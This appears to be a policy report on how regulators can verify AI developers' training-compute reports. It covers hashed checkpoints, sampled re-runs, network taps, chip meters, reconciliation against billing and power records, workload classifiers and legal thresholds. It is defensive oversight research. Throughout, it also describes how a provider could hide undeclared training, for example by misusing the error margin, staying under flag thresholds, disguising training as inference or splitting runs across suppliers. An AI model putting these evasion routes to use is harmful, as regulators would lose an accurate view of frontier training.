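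Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it combines inference and training. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training then makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Generating the attempts is inference and takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, while training on them takes 6. If the provider trains on only one token in ten, generating the attempts takes more than three times as much compute as training. In AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, working out each move took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took only 10^11. Counting only the training would have left out more than 99% of the compute.

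The guidelines don't mention reinforcement learning by name, but their general rule and their treatment of discarded samples both suggest that all the attempts count. Erben and colleagues would count them because the attempts' value depends on the particular model being trained. But they also propose letting providers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total. The reinforcement learning in the table is about 6%, so providers could leave it out of their detailed accounts. The Commission should settle this explicitly, because reinforcement learning has become a substantial part of some models' training.

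A model's total excludes abandoned runs because they did not train the model, although people learned from them. Excluding them makes sense for estimating what a model can do, but a report on how a provider used its chips should include them, as line 3 of the specimen does.

The largest number in the table comes from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. The provider must count the compute the larger model used to write the training text, but not the compute used to train the larger model itself. The smaller model may inherit much of the larger one's ability, so its compute total can make it look less capable than it is. If the report listed the larger model alongside the smaller one, the regulator could see the connection.

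Providers may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. A provider whose run really took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore report 9.3 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold, and stay within the margin. It isn't allowed to do this knowingly, because the margin is for real uncertainty, but an inspector would struggle to prove what it knew. The margin also allows a simple check, because if two estimates of the same run differ by more than a factor of about 1.86, at least one of them must be outside it.

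### Fixing the records in advance

All these calculations fail if the provider invents the inputs. To catch that, an inspector has to check the reported figure against the work the chips did. Researchers have proposed several ways of doing this, mostly for treaties between rival states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an earlier paper by Ansari, rates 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. It rates most of the technical checks on a single training run as requiring research and development, which Ansari's later paper equates with roughly five to ten years.

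A domestic regulator does not have to wait that long for all of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* observes that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for missing technology. A regulator with legal powers over a company can demand such access far more easily than one state can from another.

The simplest step is to stop the provider from rewriting its records later. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its hash. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and with a good function nobody has a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. During training, providers already save checkpoints, which are copies of the model from which they can resume after a crash. Under a commitment scheme, the provider would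 hash each checkpoint, along with a log of the data, code and settings used since the previous one, and immediately send the hashes to the regulator while keeping the files.

In the 35-day example, a checkpoint every 50 minutes would divide the run into 1,000 segments of 20 billion tokens each. A checkpoint from which training can resume takes at least a terabyte for a model of this size, so the provider would have to store more than a petabyte until the inspection was over. That storage would cost little compared with 10,000 chips.

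The hashes protect trade secrets well, because nobody can reconstruct a checkpoint from its hash. But someone could guess a short entry, such as a parameter count, by hashing likely values until one matched, so the provider should add random characters to short entries before hashing them.

If a file the inspector opens next year matches its hash, the provider hasn't changed it since sending the hash. But the log may have been false from the start, because a provider can also hash an invented log. Regulators could require commitments now, since software companies use hash functions every day. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a more ambitious version, proposed by Shavit, in which software built into the chips would take the snapshots and hash them automatically. This would make an invented log harder to produce, but it still needs development.

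### Re-running random segments

Once the regulator has all the hashes, the inspector can choose segments at random. For each segment, the provider supplies the starting checkpoint, the data and the code. The inspector repeats those 50 minutes of training and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the two match, the declared work leads from one checkpoint to the other, and the inspector can count its operations directly. If the provider had secretly trained on twice as many tokens in that segment, the result wouldn't match.

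The inspector can check a random sample of segments instead of repeating the whole run. If a share *f* of the segments is false, the chance that *n* random checks miss all of them is (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 5% of segments false and 60 checks, this is 0.95^60, or about 0.046, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. If only 1% are false, the same confidence takes about 300 checks. The inspector must choose the segments after the provider has made its commitment, because a provider that knew the choice in advance could report only those segments truthfully.

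In the example, 60 of the 1,000 segments contain 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A separate cluster of 1,000 chips would need about three weeks to repeat them at 40% utilisation. Checking one large run per quarter this way is affordable, but checking every experiment a provider conducts would be expensive.

A cheat could do the undeclared training elsewhere and insert the improved model at a single point in the log. Only one segment in 1,000 would then be false, and 60 random checks would have only a 6% chance of finding it. The inspector should therefore also choose some segments deliberately. Repeating the first segment shows whether training began from random numbers, and repeating the segments in which the parameters changed most is likely to expose an inserted model.

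The comparison is also complicated because chips round the result of each operation. Adding the same numbers in a different order therefore gives a slightly different answer, and these differences can grow over thousands of steps. The provider can force the chips to follow a fixed order, which usually slows them down, or the inspector can accept small differences. A cheat could then try to hide false work within the accepted differences. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data written to fool partial re-runs among the unsolved research problems.

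Re-running also exposes almost everything a provider wants to keep secret, including the model's parameters, its training data and its code. The usual proposal is to use a small cluster that both sides trust and let only the result of the comparison leave it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says such infrastructure would be difficult to achieve when the two sides are states. For a domestic regulator, a locked room on the provider's premises might be enough, with the regulator controlling the machines and the provider controlling what leaves the building.

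Confidential computing could eventually make the locked room less important. It encrypts the data a chip works on, so that even the machine's owner can't read them, and produces a signed statement of which code ran. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) found that the technology didn't yet work on AI chips for jobs that used several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates it as requiring research and development for regulatory use, since a large training run involves thousands of chips and the inspector would need an assurance covering all of them.

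### Proofs of learning and of training data

Proof-of-learning combines commitments and re-runs into a formal procedure. In the version that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes to Jia and colleagues, the provider regularly records the model's parameters and which pieces of data it used, in order. Training involves so many random choices that a believable record is hard to invent without doing the work. A verifier then repeats parts of the training. If the results match the record, the provider has shown that this training process produced this particular model, and the verifier can calculate the number of operations from the record.

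Shavit adapted the idea for regulation, with inspectors analysing logs from a sample of chips. Ideally, a provider would hand over a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. This would protect trade secrets, but Shavit judged such proofs too inefficient for training runs of this size and proposed a neutral cluster that both sides trust instead. He also left designing an efficient and provably secure procedure to future work. Ansari's hardware paper accordingly rates proofs of training as requiring research and development.

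Proof-of-training-data checks what data a model was trained on. A model tends to predict text it has just been trained on better than similar text it wasn't trained on. The verifier tests a checkpoint on samples of the data the provider declared for the preceding training segment and on similar text the provider kept out of training. If the model does no better on the declared data, the provider probably didn't train on that data, or didn't do so when it claimed to.

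This test takes little compute because it needs no training. Testing the example model on a million tokens takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, while re-running one segment takes 1.2 × 10^22, or 60,000 times as much. The inspector could therefore test every checkpoint and re-run training only where a checkpoint looks suspicious. The provider still has to give the verifier access to the checkpoints and samples of the data, so the provider needs the same protection as for re-running.

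The test is much better at showing that declared data were present than that undeclared data were absent, because adding a small quantity of secret data would leave the results on everything else almost unchanged. It is also a research method, with no established standard for how large a difference an inspector should expect. It provides evidence about tokens rather than FLOP, but it can support a compute figure because the number of training tokens is an input to the first formula.

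### Listening to the network

Thousands of chips can train one model only if they constantly exchange intermediate results. A network tap, a device on the cables between the chips, records this traffic. The inspector compares the recording with the traffic the declared job should have produced, for instance by re-running a segment of the job and recording its traffic too. Traffic that belongs to no declared job suggests that the chips were also doing something else.

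Taps are attractive because a provider wouldn't have to replace its chips. Baker and colleagues think some versions could be added to existing hardware, but that the strongest would need redesigned equipment next to the chips. Both sides can also inspect taps more easily than the inside of a chip, because taps are separate devices.

A tap can't detect work that stays within one chip, or within a group of chips whose connections it doesn't cover. No one has yet solved the analysis problem that Baker and colleagues describe, which is to use all the data that a cluster's chips exchanged to show that the cluster ran only the declared workload. Until researchers can do this reliably, a tap is better for catching large inconsistencies than for confirming a precise number of FLOP.

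The traffic also contains some of the provider's most valuable information, since anyone who could read all of it might be able to reconstruct parts of the model. A tap should therefore encrypt its recordings, and a trusted cluster should analyze them and release only its conclusions. A simpler tap could send out only hashes of the traffic, which the inspector would compare with hashes from a re-run. This would be very private, but it would work only if the re-run reproduced the original calculation exactly, including the rounding.

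### Counting on the chip

The most direct check would be a meter in each chip that counts its operations, much as an electricity meter counts kilowatt-hours. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and network traffic, but they are meant to help engineers find faults, and whoever controls the chip's built-in software can access them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as the cheapest basis for a meter and the weakest against a provider that wants to cheat. It still suggests adapting them in the near term for domestic regulation, where providers mostly cooperate, and keeping stronger designs for agreements between states.

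One stronger design spreads up to 10,000 small security circuits across the chip. Each uses fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. Each circuit has an allowance of computing work that runs down as the chip is used, and the chip stops working properly if nobody renews the allowance. This goes well beyond reporting, because whoever issues the renewals could switch off the provider's chips by withholding them.

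Petrie and colleagues propose a separate "guarantee processor" that sits beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitors everything going in and out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the processor erases the secret key it uses to sign its statements, so a tampered device can no longer produce valid ones. The processors can combine their counts across a training run and confirm that the total stayed below a certain number of FLOP without revealing the total or anything about the model. This protects trade secrets well, but a quarterly report would need the actual total, so the provider would have to agree to reveal slightly more.

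No such meter is ready. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. One estimate in the hardware paper is that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. During those years a provider could do undeclared training on older chips without meters.

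A meter counts executed operations, so its reading won't match a correctly completed report. For the run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, with every intermediate result recalculated once, the meters would show 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The inspector needs the details of the training setup to convert one figure into the other. The meters would also have counted the specimen provider's work on model B. Re-running declared segments would never uncover that work, because none of those segments belongs to it. But the meters would have counted it only as part of those chips' total for the quarter, without showing which operations belonged to model B.

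## Reconciling reports with chip, billing and power records

Reconciliation means comparing reported totals with records that someone else keeps, or that the company keeps for another purpose. To find model B, an inspector has to start with all the computation the provider's chips could have done in the quarter, subtract what the report accounts for, and ask about the rest.

### Two balances

One balance covers the stock of chips:

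*opening chips + purchases − disposals = closing chips*

Chips that a provider starts renting during the quarter count as purchases, and rented chips that it returns to their owner count as disposals. The specimen provider ended June with 440,000 chips, added 60,000 and gave up none, so it should have 500,000 at the end of September, which matches line 1.

The other balance covers what the chips did:

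*available chip-hours = training + inference + other work + idle time + downtime*

Available chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours the provider had them, so they depend on arrival dates as well as quantities. Suppose the provider had all 500,000 chips from 1 July but reports that the 60,000 new ones arrived halfway through the quarter. The closing count would still be right, but the reported available hours would be 66 million too low, a gap larger than model B's total use.

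The specimen's entries add up to 1,104 million chip-hours, but this proves little because a provider can always calculate one entry by subtracting the others from the total. Idle time is the obvious entry to calculate this way, since hardly anyone outside the company would question it. Checking that the entries match the total is useful only if at least one of the figures comes from another party's records.

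| Entry | Independent record | Who controls it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening chips | An inspector's count; last quarter's report | Regulator; provider | An early mistake carries forward |
| Purchases | Sales and delivery records | Chip makers, server makers, resellers | Chips may pass through several resellers |
| Disposals | Receipts from the buyer or recycler | Buyer or recycler | A chip can be scrap on paper and still run |
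| Rented chips and their hours | Cloud bills; the compute provider's own report to the regulator | Compute provider | Covers one supplier only |
| Training | Power and network records of the cluster | Compute provider, or the provider in its own buildings | Someone has to interpret the patterns |
| Inference for customers | Customers' bills and payments | Customers and banks | Free users pay nothing |
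| Internal inference and other work | Job logs | Provider | No outsider pays for the work or receives it |
| Idle time and downtime | Electricity meters; repair records | Power company; compute provider | One meter may serve many customers |

Rented chips have the best records. Heim and colleagues think customers would find it very hard or impossible to alter the technical data behind their bills, such as the hardware they requested and the hours they used it. Internal use has the worst records, which is a problem because regulators also know the least about it.

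### The residual and when to flag it

The amount left unexplained after reconciliation is the residual:

*residual = chip-hours in the independent records − chip-hours the report explains*

The residual will almost never be exactly zero, even for an honest provider, because clocks, counts and billing periods differ. The inspector therefore needs to estimate the typical size of these innocent differences, called the measurement error, and flags a residual only when it exceeds a set multiple of that error. Nuclear inspectors test their material balances in a similar way. If the chip count has an error of 1%, the hours have an error of 2%, and the two errors are unrelated, the combined error is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2%.

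The right multiple depends on how many false alarms the regulator can tolerate. If the errors are normally distributed, a threshold of twice the error wrongly flags about 2.3% of honest reports, and a threshold of three times the error wrongly flags about 0.13%. With 15 companies each filing four reports a year, the lower threshold produces one or two false alarms a year, and the higher one produces about one every twelve years.

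The higher setting also misses more omissions. An omission three times the size of the error has only an even chance of triggering a flag, and it must be about 4.6 times the error to have a 95% chance. For the specimen provider, an error of 1% is 11 million chip-hours. If the provider had left model B's 60 million hours out of its report, the inspector would almost certainly notice. With an error of 2%, the measured gap would have to reach 66 million hours to trigger a flag, so the inspector would probably miss the omission.

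A provider that knows the multiple can stay just below it every quarter. The inspector can catch this by adding up the residuals over time, because hidden use grows in proportion to the number of quarters, while random error grows only with its square root. If a provider hides twice the quarterly error each quarter, after a year it has hidden eight times that error, but the error in the total has only doubled. The total residual is therefore four times its error, and the inspector flags it. This method doesn't work for an error that repeats, such as a meter that always reads 2% low.

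Regulators should also question a large negative residual. If a provider reports more work than its known chips could have done, it may have chips that nobody has counted.

### A fixed error in a growing fleet

In 90 days, 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and 40% utilisation do about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. An inspector whose estimate is off by 5% could miss 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model above the EU's notification threshold. With a fleet ten times larger, the inspector could miss 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which also exceeds the American states' threshold. An inspector who flags only gaps between the report and the estimate of at least three times the error could miss three times as much.

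Legal thresholds are fixed numbers of FLOP, but measurement error grows in proportion to the fleet's total compute. To detect 10^25 FLOP, the inspector must keep the error below about 3.2% for the smaller fleet and 0.32% for the larger one. Replacing the chips with faster ones has the same effect as adding more of them.

The absolute size of a hidden run matters even if its size relative to the largest declared runs stays the same. If those runs also grow tenfold, 5% of the fleet can still hide the same fraction of one of them. But if better algorithms keep having the effect of doubling compute every nine months, a hidden run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP two years from now will achieve as much as a run of about 10^26 FLOP does today, and a run of the same size will achieve more each year after that.

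The percentage error can be smaller for a larger fleet, though. If the fleet consists of ten sites, each with an unrelated error of 5%, the errors partly cancel and the error for the whole fleet is 1.6%. The hidden amount falls to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The errors don't cancel if the inspector makes the same mistaken assumption at every site, such as a wrong utilisation figure. This is a good reason to reconcile in chip-hours, which the inspector can count, and to convert to FLOP as late as possible.

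### Three ways around utilisation

The inspector eventually has to convert the records into FLOP, because providers report training runs in that unit. Heim and colleagues introduced the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much compute a customer has used on a given cluster. Baker and colleagues use it more broadly, for checking that declared work explains a high enough fraction of the compute used. They would take the figures from sensors, such as power meters in sealed housings.

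No sensor can directly measure how many useful operations a chip performs. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the quality of the engineering. They offer three ways to deal with this in a working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed.

The simplest is to assume that the provider ran its declared work efficiently. Sensors count the hours for which chips were active, and the inspector calculates how many of those hours the declared work should have taken:

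*chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)*

The assumed utilisation is deliberately high. Model A's 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP took 88 million chip-hours at 35%, but an inspector who assumes 50% will accept only 61 million, leaving an honest provider to explain more than 26 million. If the inspector instead assumes 35% and the provider secretly achieves 50%, the provider can hide about 26 million chip-hours, enough for another 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Any assumption risks one of these errors, and Baker and colleagues prefer to risk false alarms. They would then reduce the false alarms by using the best utilisation achievable in practice and even helping inefficient operators to reach it.

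The inspector can also estimate the operations from electricity use. If each of the 100,000 chips in the earlier example draws 700 watts while performing 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, it performs about 5.7 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. Over 90 days, the chips use about 150 gigawatt-hours, which corresponds to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The inspector doesn't have to assume how busy the chips were, but does have to assume how much of the work was repeated. If the inspector allows for no repeated calculations, a provider that recalculated every intermediate result once will be unable to account for a quarter of its chips' operations. The method suits inference better because inference normally involves no such repetition.

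The difficult part is estimating the number of operations per joule, which changes with the number format, the amount of data moving to and from memory, the chip's clock speed and the cooling. When Meta trained Llama 3, even the time of day changed the training speed by 1–2%. The inspector may only be able to produce a set of possible totals, one if the chip was training and another if it was running inference, and a provider could exploit the choice. In an example from the paper, one server can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The provider claims the 100-unit job on each server and secretly does the 200-unit one. The inspector can defend against this by rejecting combinations that no sensible operator would choose.

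The remaining method relies on every job having a physical signature, such as the rise and fall of its power draw or its network traffic. The inspector counts the chip-hours whose signature fits a declared job. Utilisation affects the count only through the expected signature, which the inspector has to work out by running the job on similar chips or by modelling it. The method fails if a provider can finish a job in fewer hours without changing its signature. Nobody yet knows how feasible that is, and Baker and colleagues recommend testing it.

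The location of the meters affects all three methods. A few ordinary meters can measure a whole data centre, but their readings include cooling, networking and other processors. Measuring each AI chip separately would be more precise but might mean redesigning the servers to fit a device between every chip and its power supply. For a domestic regulator, assuming efficient execution seems the best place to start, because compute providers already list the hours in their bills and can explain low utilisation. The regulator can then use pattern matching where the explanation isn't convincing.

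### Telling training from other work

An inspector with a perfect count of chip-hours still wouldn't discover model B, because the provider reported the model's 60 million hours as research. The inspector also has to know what kind of work the chips were doing. Workload classification is meant to determine this without looking at the customer's code or data.

Heim and colleagues expect large training runs to stand out because they occupy tens of thousands of chips, keep them busy at a fairly constant rate, produce regular patterns of traffic between them, and exchange little data with the internet. In six interviews, commercial compute providers said they often already collect this kind of data to improve their services. For model B, size alone would help distinguish a large training run from a collection of small experiments, because the provider must have kept about 80,000 chips busy all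 month to use 60 million chip-hours within August.

Policy papers often cite an accuracy of 95% for automatic classifiers. The experiments tested how well classifiers could tell which neural network a job was training, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the figure as accuracy in identifying AI training. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published records of 3,430 labelled jobs from a university computing centre, all of them training jobs. The task was to identify which of 26 neural networks, from ten families, a job was training, using a minute of readings on each chip's activity, memory, temperature and power. The best classifier was right 93% of the time.

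Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised this to over 95% by summarising readings from each whole job instead of taking a short sample. They did not test whether their classifiers could tell training from inference or withstand attempts to fool them. The result may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers seem to have divided the data by chip rather than by job, so readings from one job could have appeared in both the training and test data. The chips were Nvidia V100s, several generations older than those in today's largest clusters.

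Two 2026 papers report more relevant tests. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 and separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models the classifier had not seen. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. A classifier prepared for disguises in general, but not for the one being tested, caught at least 99% of the training in three of the four cases. A developer hiding training would choose the fourth, and the researchers say their attacks are not a comprehensive test. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses the chips' own software readings instead, and 59 of the 93 training jobs in its data were disguised.

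These experiments used readings from individual chips or jobs, but a regulator might have only the power meter for a whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this case in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their method looks for the regular rhythm that training produces when thousands of chips repeat the same steps together. Only one of eight disguises worked, and it involved wildly varying the amount of work in each cycle. This hid the training from many short observations, but most runs could still be detected from a full day of readings. In small-scale tests, the disguise also meant that training needed roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result. If that holds for large runs, the disguise would use millions of chip-hours that the provider would have to explain.

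Researchers have now tested classifiers against deliberate disguise, although the MIT results don't include such a test. Nobody has yet tested classifiers on a real cluster of frontier size against a well-funded opponent.

Even a good classifier produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose compute providers run 1,000 large jobs in a quarter, ten of which are undeclared training runs, and the classifier mislabels 5% of undeclared runs and 5% of other jobs. It will flag nine or ten of the undeclared runs and about 50 other jobs. Heim and colleagues therefore warn that a 5% error rate may be too high if each flag leads to a report to the government. They suggest that compute providers ask customers what a large job is for, compare the answer with the classifier's result, and investigate further when the two differ or the result is uncertain. Used this way, a classifier helps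 an inspector decide which of the 420 million research hours to ask about, and a false alarm leads to an extra question.

### A simulation with two ledgers

No regulator has yet reconciled an AI company's compute report, so evidence on how well reconciliation works has to come from elsewhere. *The Two-Ledger Model* (Acharya, 2026) addresses a similar problem in ordinary businesses that buy AI services from several suppliers. One ledger contains the suppliers' bills, and the other contains the business's own record of every model call, priced from a list. The difference between them consists of several innocent discrepancies plus any use that the business paid for but never recorded, such as AI access that a team bought on its own.

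Acharya generated 20,000 artificial business transactions, which led to almost 110,000 calls to AI models. He then planted unrecorded use of up to 8% of the recorded amount and added complications, including wrong prices, rounding, idle reserved capacity and late billing of some use from the last six hours of the period. The reconciliation program used only the two ledgers, the price list and a contract for reserved capacity. After it removed the effects of prices, timing and idle capacity, its estimates of unrecorded use as a share of the bill were within 0.24 percentage points of the true values. In the largest case, unrecorded use was 6.56% of the bill and the program estimated 6.33%.

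A simulation like this can show that the method is sound, because the researcher knows the right answer and can see whether the program finds it. It can also show where the program goes wrong, and here the program consistently found slightly too little. But it can't show how large the errors would be in practice. Acharya chose the amount of rounding and late billing, and says a trial with a real business is still needed. Every discrepancy was also of a kind the program had been designed to handle. Real records contain other kinds, such as those that arise when two suppliers count chips differently.

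Two differences from AI regulation matter more. First, nobody in the simulation tried to deceive the program. A provider that wanted to hide model B could invent usage records for that model's hours, and the two ledgers would agree. Second, the method finds only billed use, so it would find nothing on chips that the provider owns.

The step-by-step removal of innocent causes is still worth copying. The specimen provider's 450,000 rented chips should produce 994 million chip-hours. Suppose its suppliers' bills add up to 1,044 million, which is 50 million more. One supplier, with 250,000 of the chips, included the last two days of June in its bill, which accounts for 12 million hours. Replacement chips that the provider paid for but never used account for another 8 million, leaving a residual of 30 million. If the measurement error is 8 million, the inspector should flag the residual because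 it is almost four times as large. At 35% utilisation, 30 million chip-hours would be enough for about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Chips without good records

Bills are most useful for checking companies that rent computing power. A provider that uses its own data centres has no rental bills to check, and it controls the job logs, the network records and most of the meters. The regulator can still use the chip sellers' records and the power company's bill, but these give only rough limits on what the chips did. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and whistleblower protection in such cases. They see a similar but milder problem when a compute provider has close financial ties to an AI company, because both benefit if the AI company advances quickly.

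If a provider divides a run of 10^26 FLOP equally among ten compute suppliers, each supplier sees only 10^25 FLOP. Splitting a run takes time and effort, and Heim and colleagues doubt that many companies could find ten suppliers with enough spare chips. A provider could also train on one supplier's chips for a month, then move the half-finished model to another supplier and continue training there. To catch this, the regulator needs to know the speed of the cluster at each supplier as well as the total FLOP. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites an argument by Seferis and Fist that such splitting is detectable if someone can classify the work at each site.

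Foreign sites raise mainly legal problems. A regulator can require a company in its territory to declare the chips it has abroad, and the payments for them should appear in the company's accounts. But the regulator may have no power over the foreign landlord, and local privacy law may forbid the landlord from answering. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States. Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers report to the customer's home government if that country is an ally and the two governments share some of the information.

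Chips that appear in no report are the hardest to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a large training run no longer has to take place in one building. Inspectors could begin with a physical count, then use security cameras to check that the counted chips stay in place. A domestic regulator could do much of this tracking with a register of large chip sales and transfers. The register would supply the purchases and disposals in the stock balance, but it would miss smuggled chips and chips bought before it began.

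### Reports from compute providers

The most useful addition to a provider's report would be a second report on the same chips from the company that rents them out. Tax authorities make a similar comparison between an employee's return and the employer's. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the use of compute providers' billing records as currently deployable, and the main limitation it identifies is that each company's records cover only its own chips. A regulator that received all the reports could add them up without competing cloud companies having to show one another their customer lists.

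The report could be short. For each customer above a certain size, it would give the customer's name and owners, the number and type of chips, the dates, the chip-hours, the site, and the largest number of chips that worked together on one job. The last figure would let the regulator see a large August job that matches nothing in line 3. Without it, the regulator would receive a total in which model B is just another 60 million hours. At least 30,000 of the 80,000 chips must have been rented, because the provider owns only 50,000.

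None of this works unless compute providers know who their customers are. One AI company could open accounts through five subsidiaries, each using too little compute to have to report. Customers can also falsify much of the information they give when opening an account, such as names and addresses. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers check their largest customers the way banks check high-risk clients, which includes finding out who ultimately owns the company. These checks would be a lot of work if they applied to everyone who rents a server, but very few customers rent tens of thousands of AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a related proposal by Egan and Heim, in which providers would track each customer's total chip-hours and trigger a warning when the total reaches fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at code or data.

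A compute provider could still lie to protect a good customer. But it earns revenue from the hours it would have to conceal, and its shareholders and tax authorities expect to see that revenue in full. It would have to give them one set of figures and the AI regulator another. Having to keep two sets of figures deters most independent companies, but probably has less effect on those that have invested heavily in the customer.

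The main drawback is the risk to confidentiality. Chip-hours can reveal an upcoming training run, and more detailed readings might reveal something about the model's design. A government database of such figures would attract spies and competitors. Some compute providers also develop AI models, so requiring them to classify their customers' work would give them a reason to study their rivals. Foreign customers may distrust the arrangement and take their business to a country without it.

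Some of these drawbacks can be avoided by applying the duty only to very large customers, excluding code, data and model weights, and forbidding the compute provider to use the information for anything else. Heim and colleagues mention a more private option, in which compute providers would report a customer only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would protect honest customers well, but it would make reconciliation impossible, because the regulator can't calculate a residual without the totals. It would also let a company that earns money from the customer decide what is suspicious. Quarterly totals for every large customer, with detailed records only on request, seem a better compromise.

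Compute providers' reports would still cover only rented chips. The specimen provider's own 50,000 chips supplied 110 million chip-hours during the quarter. If it had trained model B slowly on its own chips instead, compute providers would have had nothing to report.

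## Thresholds that set who reports, and events that trigger a report

These checks apply only to companies that have to report, so a law needs a threshold to determine which ones do. Lawmakers have based thresholds on the compute used to train a single model, the speed of a cluster, and a company's revenue or spending. A threshold can fail if outsiders can't tell whether a company exceeds it, if its significance shifts as technology changes, or if companies arrange their work to stay below it.

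Laws also need triggers. A trigger is an event that a company must report before its next periodic report is due.

### The compute behind one model

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the American one of 10^26 have different legal effects. The EU AI Act presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, but the provider can contest this. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that this power could cover ESM3, a protein model trained with only 10^24 FLOP. The FRONTIER Act's threshold provisions include no such power.

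A company can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, so it knows in advance whether it will have to report. An inspector can recalculate the total afterwards, but not precisely enough to settle cases close to the threshold.

A bigger problem is that fixed compute thresholds become outdated in two ways. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites estimates that the training compute of the most advanced models grows four- to fivefold each year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six. As training compute grows, more models exceed a fixed threshold. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold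 in the following months.

Meanwhile, better algorithms make models below the threshold more capable. President Biden's executive order set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. Three years later, matching the performance of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP at that time would take about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP if algorithms improved twofold a year, and under 5 × 10^23 if they improved sixfold. With a doubling every nine months, the estimate used earlier, it would take about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold. These estimates differ too much for a legislature to set a schedule of future thresholds in law.

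Raising the threshold spares companies that are no longer near the frontier from reporting, but it lets a larger number of capable models go unreported. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to lighten the burden on local firms. No single number can both select the few leading developers and catch every model with a dangerous ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore recommends using the threshold as a filter to identify models for closer scrutiny, and having a way to update it.

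A newer model can need less training compute than an older one, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4.5. A clearer example is V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek's technical report lists 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula for training compute. That is about a third of the EU's threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but V3 beat it on most of the tests in DeepSeek's own comparison.

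Developers also now use more of a model's compute after the main training run. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as the main training run. The FRONTIER Act would count reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning, so a provider would have to keep a running total. A model at 8 × 10^25 FLOP when the provider's staff started using it could cross the threshold months later, after another 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning.

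Inference counts towards none of these thresholds. Ansari compared the EU AI Act, the 2023 executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none imposes any duty on inference. Yet according to figures cited by Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, inference accounted for 60% of Google's machine-learning energy use from 2019 to 2021, and 65% of the energy use of a Meta language model in 2022. Both figures predate models that reason at length, which use far more inference for each answer.

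### The speed of a cluster

A cluster's peak speed is the easiest of these measures to check. An inspector counts the chips and multiplies by the manufacturer's peak speed per chip, without needing to know the utilisation. Peak speed also gives an earlier warning, because a company must have the cluster before it can train the model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats speed as a sign of a cluster's capacity for large-scale training.

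A company can still do a lot of training on a cluster below a speed threshold. At 40% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the Commerce rule's threshold of 10^20 operations per second completes a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A cluster of 80,000 H100s, which is below the threshold, takes 36 days. The company would have had to report that run under the rule's separate training threshold, but would not have had to report the cluster. A provider with 480,000 chips could split them into six such clusters and not have to report any of them under the cluster threshold.

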